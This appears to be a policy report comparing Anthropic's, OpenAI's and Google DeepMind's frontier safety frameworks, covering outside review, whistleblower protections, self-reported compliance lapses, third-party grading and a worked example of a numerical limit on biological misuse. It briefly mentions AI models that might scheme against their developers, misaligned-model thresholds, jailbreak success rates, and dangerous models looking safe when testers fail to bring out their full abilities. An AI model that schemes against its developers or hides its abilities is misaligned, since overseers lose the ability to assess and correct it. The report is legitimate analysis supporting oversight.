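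Reviewers receive a Risk Report with only the redactions that Anthropic considers legally necessary. Anthropic asks them to publish comments within 30 days that assess the quality of its reasoning, note any disagreement with its main claims, and say whether the public redactions are reasonable. They must not reveal confidential information, but Anthropic can't otherwise restrict what they publish, including criticism of how it handled the review.

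These are good rules, but Anthropic has to use them only if the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits information that a reasonable outside researcher would need to judge the risk. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the trust can each decide that the redactions meet the second condition. A model that was extremely dangerous in the hands of a weapons team but couldn't automate AI research would not trigger a mandatory review, although the trust could request one.

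Anthropic's November finding on automated research does not necessarily trigger the review rule, because the finding concerned future models and the rule applies only when a particular model crosses the threshold. Anthropic has gone further than the rule requires. For example, METR reviewed part of the August 2026 Risk Report when Anthropic still believed its models were below the threshold.

Anthropic also promises to hire an outside firm about once a year to check whether it followed its main procedures. The firm would check whether a Risk Report came out on time and went to the right people, but not whether its conclusions were correct. Anthropic could therefore pass even if it had wrongly found that a model was below CB-2. The policy does not commit Anthropic to publishing the results.

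OpenAI leaves itself more freedom, writing in its Frontier Governance Framework that it "may" seek outside help to assess risks or judge whether its safeguards are sufficient. Under the EU's code, independent evaluators should test a new model unless it is at least as safe as one already assessed, or the company has searched and can't find anyone qualified. OpenAI has agreed to follow the code, so the law may hold it to more outside testing than its own framework does.

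Google DeepMind's framework covers oversight in the least detail. It doesn't name its decision-makers, and it contains nothing comparable to Anthropic's rules on reviewers or Anthropic's yearly compliance check. Google did use outside testers for Gemini 4 Argon, but the framework doesn't require them, so Google could release its next model without any and not violate the framework.

Government institutes can run tests that private reviewers usually can't, partly because the institutes have access to classified knowledge about weapons. Anthropic lists the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) among its outside evaluators, along with METR. In August 2024, both Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements that let CAISI's predecessor test major new models before and after release.

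These arrangements are voluntary, and neither institute can block a release. A result like the UK institute's on GPT-6 Astra can also arrive long after the release. To get such evidence before a launch, a company would have to give testers early access and enough time, which none of the three frameworks guarantees.

### What employees can report

Outside reviewers mostly see what a company shows them, so employees are often the first who could notice a broken promise. SB 53 bars developers from retaliating against employees who report certain dangers, and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for reporting. According to Steptoe, once an employee who sues makes an initial showing of retaliation, the burden of proof shifts to the company.

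Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed the law's protection to employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A salesperson who learned that the company had switched off a safeguard might not qualify. California's general whistleblower law would still protect that person for reporting a suspected crime or legal violation, but breaking a purely voluntary promise may not be a crime or a violation.

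Legislators also removed contractors from SB 53's whistleblower protections. Contractors were the people using Anthropic's models during the eleven months when its biological classifiers did not cover their platforms. A contractor who reported that the model was answering questions it should have blocked would have had no protection under the bill.

Anthropic's policy fills some of these gaps for its staff. Employees can report possible violations anonymously and choose among several recipients, including an executive who does not report to the Responsible Scaling Officer. If the complaint is about that officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. The board receives a summary every quarter and hears promptly about any confirmed report that involves a material safety risk. Anthropic "may" then tell the public, but doesn't have to. The updated rules Anthropic published in March 2026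 also let employees ask informally whether something might be a violation.

Anthropic also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements, which forbid people from criticising an employer, to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns publicly. At least 200 employees receive the unredacted Risk Reports and can tell if the public version leaves out something important. Until July 2026, Anthropic promised the unredacted reports to all staff with regular clearance, a much larger group. It narrowed access because some information was highly sensitive and the company was growing.

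Anthropic has sometimes reported its own failures. In October 2024 it listed four ways in which it had fallen short of the first version of its policy:

- It finished one round of tests three days late.
- It replaced the tasks in its test of autonomy without updating the policy, which one reading of the text required.
- It left some basic techniques out of its tests, such as letting the model try several times and choosing the best answer.
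- It did not design the tests in one area to show that models were a full safety margin below the danger level.

Anthropic said all four problems posed minimal risk. The third was probably the most important, because a dangerous model can look safe if testers don't bring out its full abilities. Publishing the list was useful, since outsiders could hardly have found most of them themselves.

Anthropic's response was less reassuring. It addressed the third problem by starting to track gaps in its testing methods. But it dealt with the first by extending the time allowed between tests from three months to six, and with the fourth by replacing the fixed safety margin with informal estimates. Both changes may have been sensible, as Anthropic argued that the old schedule rushed its staff and that nobody could measure the margin reliably. But they also meant that the same conduct would no longer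 count as a failure. A company can also report only the failures it has noticed, and Anthropic missed the gap in its contractor safeguards for months.

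## How researchers have compared and graded the frameworks

Reviewers chosen by a company may see its confidential evidence, but most outside researchers have only what it publishes. Several groups have compared the frameworks using these public documents. Anthropic usually comes first and Google DeepMind usually third, but none of the three does well. The top score in the most detailed study is Anthropic's 34%, and the highest grade for a framework in the newest index is a B-.

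### Who graded what

Some comparisons describe the frameworks without grading them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, last updated in December 2025, lists features that many companies' policies share, such as conditions for halting deployment and plans for oversight. *We read every lab's safety plan so you don't have to* (2025) found that the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind policies have a similar basic structure. Lists like these make gaps easy to spot, but they don't show how firm each promise is, because a company that "will" halt and one that "may consider" halting can both be listed as having the same feature.

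*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies risks, analyses them, treats them and governs its decisions, with equal weight for each of these four areas. Frameworks lose points for vague wording such as "may". The researchers work at SaferAI, a nonprofit that also publishes ratings of AI companies. They graded only the promises in the frameworks, whereas SaferAI's first ratings, in 2024, also counted system cards and research papers.

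In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, including safety frameworks. Each expert graded only some areas and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades. The experts used public evidence and a survey, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all answered.

AI Lab Watch (2025), a scorecard by Zach Stein-Perlman, gave more weight to what companies do, including their safety research and their preparations for extreme security threats.

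| Grader | What the score covers | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stelling and colleagues | Text of the framework | 34% | 33% | 20% |
| Future of Life Institute, July 2026 | Framework | B- | C+ | C |
| Future of Life Institute, July 2026 | Company as a whole | C+ | C | C |
| AI Lab Watch, July 2025 | Company as a whole | 27% | 17% | 21% |
| AI Lab Watch, July 2025 | Preventing misuse | 12% | 5% | 4% |

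Anthropic's framework scored 34%, and the median framework scored 18%. Stelling and colleagues call their standard aspirational, because it comes from industries that have managed dangerous technology for decades. A score of 34% doesn't mean that Anthropic does a third of what is needed to prevent a catastrophe.

A company that copied the best existing promise on every criterion would score 54%. Such a company would outscore the median by the most in governance, 75% to 20%. Google DeepMind scored only 12% in governance, although measures such as a risk committee or an internal audit don't require a scientific breakthrough.

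Some of the best promises come from companies with less advanced models, perhaps because these companies are less likely to have to keep them. G42, an Emirati company, came third overall and scored 90% for its commitment to outside audits. SaferAI had helped write G42's framework, a conflict of interest that the researchers disclose.

### The weakest points on misuse

Stelling and colleagues gave all three companies 40% for their safeguards against misuse, the highest score among the twelve. The companies described their safeguards reasonably well but did badly at showing that these would be enough.

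| Criterion | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defines its safeguards precisely | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Shows that the safeguards meet the company's own standard | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Has outsiders verify this | 10% | 25% | 0% |
| Sets a measurable target for the safeguards | 10% | 10% | 0% |
| Sets a limit on acceptable risk | 7% | 16% | 4% |
| Looks for kinds of risk that nobody has yet identified | 0% | 0% | 0% |

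A measurable target could be that no more than 1% of jailbreak attempts succeed. Without such a target, a company can test its classifiers thoroughly, publish the results and still decide afterwards whether the classifiers were good enough. OpenAI leaves such targets to its staff.

The zeros in the last row matter most for misuse that doesn't fit an existing category. In its first framework, from 2023, OpenAI described a dedicated effort to find new categories of risk and admitted that its list was almost certainly incomplete. Stelling and colleagues found no comparable process in the 2025 version.

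These scores measure what a company has written, so a careful company with a vague framework can score lower than a careless one with a detailed framework. A company can also earn points for having a threshold that is set far too high. Anthropic's policy had the best score for treating risks, 41%. It was in force while the company's biological classifiers were switched off for contractors, which no one could have learned from reading the policy.

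The Future of Life Institute looks at more evidence but has a similar problem. It says it can't assess how much companies invest in protecting model weights because they rarely disclose it, and it has to assume official reports are truthful. Anthropic disclosed the contractor gap in August 2026, about a month after the institute published its latest index.

### Does OpenAI's framework guarantee anything?

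Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, examined what the framework would make anyone do. They used a method from research on how objects shape behaviour, which distinguishes, for example, a speed bump that discourages fast driving from a locked gate that prevents entry. They sorted OpenAI's rules by whether each one demands, requests, encourages or merely allows an action.

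Researchers concluded that OpenAI's framework requests tests for a few dangers but does not require any. It leaves 21 of the 24 categories in a large database of AI risks without systematic tests. It also allows the chief executive to reject the Safety Advisory Group's advice or decide without consulting it.

The point about the chief executive matters most for misuse, because the person who wants to launch a model can overrule staff who think its safeguards are too weak. The Future of Life Institute's panel also wants OpenAI to remove this power. Stelling and colleagues, by contrast, gave OpenAI 90% for having an advisory committee and 50% for having people who can challenge management, and mentioned the override only under the second criterion.

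Coggins and colleagues also doubt that OpenAI's board is independent enough to check the chief executive, partly because the chief executive co-leads its safety committee. They cite an OpenAI notice from May 2024, which is probably out of date.

Their finding that the framework requires nothing is less informative. One of their reasons is that the framework is "materially nothing more than a PDF file", but that is true of every company's policy, so this reason can't distinguish a strict framework from a loose one. A published document can also become binding if a law such as SB 53 requires the company to follow it.

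They also say that OpenAI *encourages* the release of models with "Medium" capability for severe harm, because the 2025 version dropped that category and requires no extra safeguards below High. "Allows" would be more accurate, since OpenAI has to set the threshold somewhere, and setting it at High doesn't encourage anyone to release models just below it.

The paper's title is still right in the narrow sense that OpenAI's leaders could set the framework's safeguards aside without breaking its rules. But a framework can influence a company without guaranteeing anything, as OpenAI's did when the company restricted work on Astra.

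### Why graders disagree about the same framework

Two graders differed widely on Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework, version 3.0. Stelling and colleagues thought it was weaker than version 2.0 in several ways and scored it one point below Meta's framework. The Future of Life Institute's experts raised Google DeepMind's grade, placing it level with Anthropic and OpenAI and well ahead of Meta.

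The table shows the Future of Life Institute's grades for the frameworks alone. The first row comes from the July 2025 edition of its *AI Safety Index* and the second from the December 2025 edition.

| Edition | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | C | C | D+ | D+ |
| December 2025 | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| July 2026 | B- | C+ | C | C- |

Anthropic and OpenAI each went up one step between July and December 2025 without changing their frameworks, so part of Google DeepMind's three-step rise probably had a cause other than its new text. The panel may have become slightly more generous or seen different evidence. The experts probably also liked something in version 3.0, since Google DeepMind rose more than the other two companies.

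That version covered more dangers because Google had added a threshold for manipulation and expanded its rules on misaligned models. The institute later listed this wider coverage among the company's improvements. An expert who worries most about risks that a framework leaves out would have good reason to raise the grade.

Stelling and colleagues looked more closely at how precise the promises were, and found that Google had made several of them vaguer:

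- The threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons had mentioned specific kinds of help, such as scientific protocols that also have peaceful uses. It now referred to "uplift in reference scenarios".
- Two cyberattack thresholds with numerical benchmarks became one general threshold.
- Google had said it *would* update a safety case after new attack tests. Now it *may* do so "if deemed necessary".
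- Three named councils that had overseen the process became an "appropriate governance function".
- A new clause let Google take competitors' models into account when deciding whether to release its own.

Both groups could be right, because a company can cover more risks while promising less about each one. The loss of precision matters more to someone who wants to know whether Google would hold back a model that helps novices make biological weapons, because the manipulation threshold doesn't address that question.

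The comparison with Meta also depends on how much each area counts. Meta scored higher than Google DeepMind on identifying risks (23% to 22%), analysing them (27% to 21%) and governance (15% to 12%), while Google DeepMind scored higher on treating risks (27% to 20%). If the four areas count equally, Meta leads by less than a percentage point. If treating risks counted double, Google DeepMind would lead by about 21.8% to 21.0%.

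Different weights can't explain the whole disagreement, though. The institute bases this part of its index on SaferAI's own indicators, and even in its best area Google DeepMind was only seven points ahead of Meta, so the experts must also have judged some of the same promises differently. Outsiders can't tell which ones because the institute keeps individual grades confidential. Stelling and colleagues, by contrast, publish their reasoning for every score.

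AI Lab Watch ranked Google DeepMind above OpenAI. Most of that lead came from Google DeepMind's safety research, planning and work on models that might scheme against their developers. OpenAI scored one point higher on preventing misuse, and for readers interested only in misuse, that score is more useful than the overall ranking.

### What a numerical limit on biological misuse would look like

Among other things, the panel advises all three companies to make their thresholds measurable. Stelling and colleagues go further and ask for a *risk tolerance*, the largest risk a company is willing to accept. Ideally it combines how bad a harm is with how likely it is over a given period. Their example is less than a 1% chance per year of more than $500 million in economic damage. For chemical and biological weapons, they suggest counting deaths but don't propose a number.

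Older industries already use such limits. Aircraft designers generally have to show that a system failure that would destroy the plane will happen less than once in a billion flight hours. The US nuclear regulator uses a benchmark of one core-damaging accident per 10,000 years of reactor operation.

OpenAI defines how large a severe harm is but sets no limit on how likely one may be, and Stelling and colleagues gave it a score of 10% for this. METR notes that two other developers, xAI and Magic, rely heavily on numerical benchmarks, but these can't replace such a limit because they measure what a model can do, not how many people it might harm.

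To use invented figures, a complete limit for biological misuse might require that the chance of a company's models providing decisive help in an attack that kills more than 1,000 people stay below one in 10,000 per year. The company could then calculate how effective its safeguards must be to meet that limit.

1. Five people or groups a year seriously attempt an attack and turn to the company's model for help.
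2. Without safeguards, the model would raise each one's chance of success by one percentage point.
3. The unprotected model would therefore cause about 0.05 extra attacks a year (5 × 0.01), or one every 20 years.
4. To get from 0.05 down to 0.0001, the safeguards may fail against no more than one attacker in 500, or 0.2%.

Testers could check a target of 0.2% far more easily than OpenAI's promise to "sufficiently minimize" a risk. But a single limit would apply equally to an attack that kills 1,000 people and one that kills a million, so the company would probably need a second, much lower limit for epidemics.

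The difficulty is in the first two steps. If the estimates of how many attackers there are and how much the model helps them could each be ten times too high or too low, the permitted failure rate could be anywhere from 0.002% to 20%. The same classifier could pass easily or fail badly depending on the assumptions the company chose.

This is essentially Anthropic's reason for not turning its test results into a figure for real-world risk. Aviation engineers have records from millions of flights, and mechanical failures don't involve an adversary who adapts to inspections. Nuclear power is a closer comparison, because serious accidents are rare and engineers have to estimate their likelihood from the measured failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts. Nobody has similar data on people who try to make biological weapons, and Stelling and colleagues point out that AI companies can't safely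 learn from accidents as older industries did.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has raised a different objection. Stelling and colleagues report that it warned fixed thresholds could put a company at a disadvantage if competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards. That is an argument for setting the same limit for every company, but it doesn't show that a limit is impossible to write.

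The difficulty of measuring risk is a good reason not to treat one number as exact, but a weaker reason to publish nothing, because a company that releases a model has already accepted some level of risk, even if it hasn't written that level down. The company could publish a range and the assumptions behind it, and outsiders would notice if it later raised its limit from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000.

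A limit on risk would also mean more if the company didn't set it alone. In aviation and nuclear power, regulators set the standard. Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic and OpenAI 0% and Google DeepMind 10% for seeking public or regulatory guidance on how much risk is acceptable.

### Which scores are out of date

Stelling and colleagues graded version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework and version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's, which have since been replaced by versions 3.4 and 3.1. Their score of 33% for OpenAI still applies to the company's current framework. SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute.

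Google DeepMind's score would probably rise a little. It lost points for having only one level of threshold for most risks, and version 3.1 added the TCL and a clearer five-step process for managing risk. Its governance score might barely change, because *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* found that the new governance section doesn't say who can block a release or what happens when teams disagree. The framework also says Google may involve outsiders "as needed", and wording like that loses points.

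Anthropic's score under its current policy is harder to guess. Version 2.2 of the policy earned 50% for its promise to pause and 100% for its fixed schedule of tests. Anthropic has since dropped the general promise to pause, and the current policy no longer names the tests the company will run. But it could gain points for its regular Risk Reports and its rules on outside review.

The institute's panel raised its grade for Anthropic's framework from C+ to B- after the rewrite, but told the company to reverse the change to its pause promise. The experts were probably rewarding detail and openness, since the institute praises the framework's commitments to third-party audits. GovAI was more cautious about the same reforms, writing that until independent reviewers play a larger role, Anthropic "will effectively be grading its own homework".

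The panel also found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or dropped promises to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have built a lasting replacement. Anthropic's public defence of its rewrite answers part of the criticism by giving a reason to drop a promise to stop even if rivals continue. It is less convincing as a reason to avoid measurable thresholds, which a company can publish whatever its rivals do.

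Even the July 2026 grades leave out the most revealing tests of the frameworks so far, because the institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June. After that date, OpenAI released a model it rated Critical, Google reported that it couldn't rule out that Gemini 4 Argon had reached a CCL, and Anthropic held back new models because its classifiers weren't good enough.
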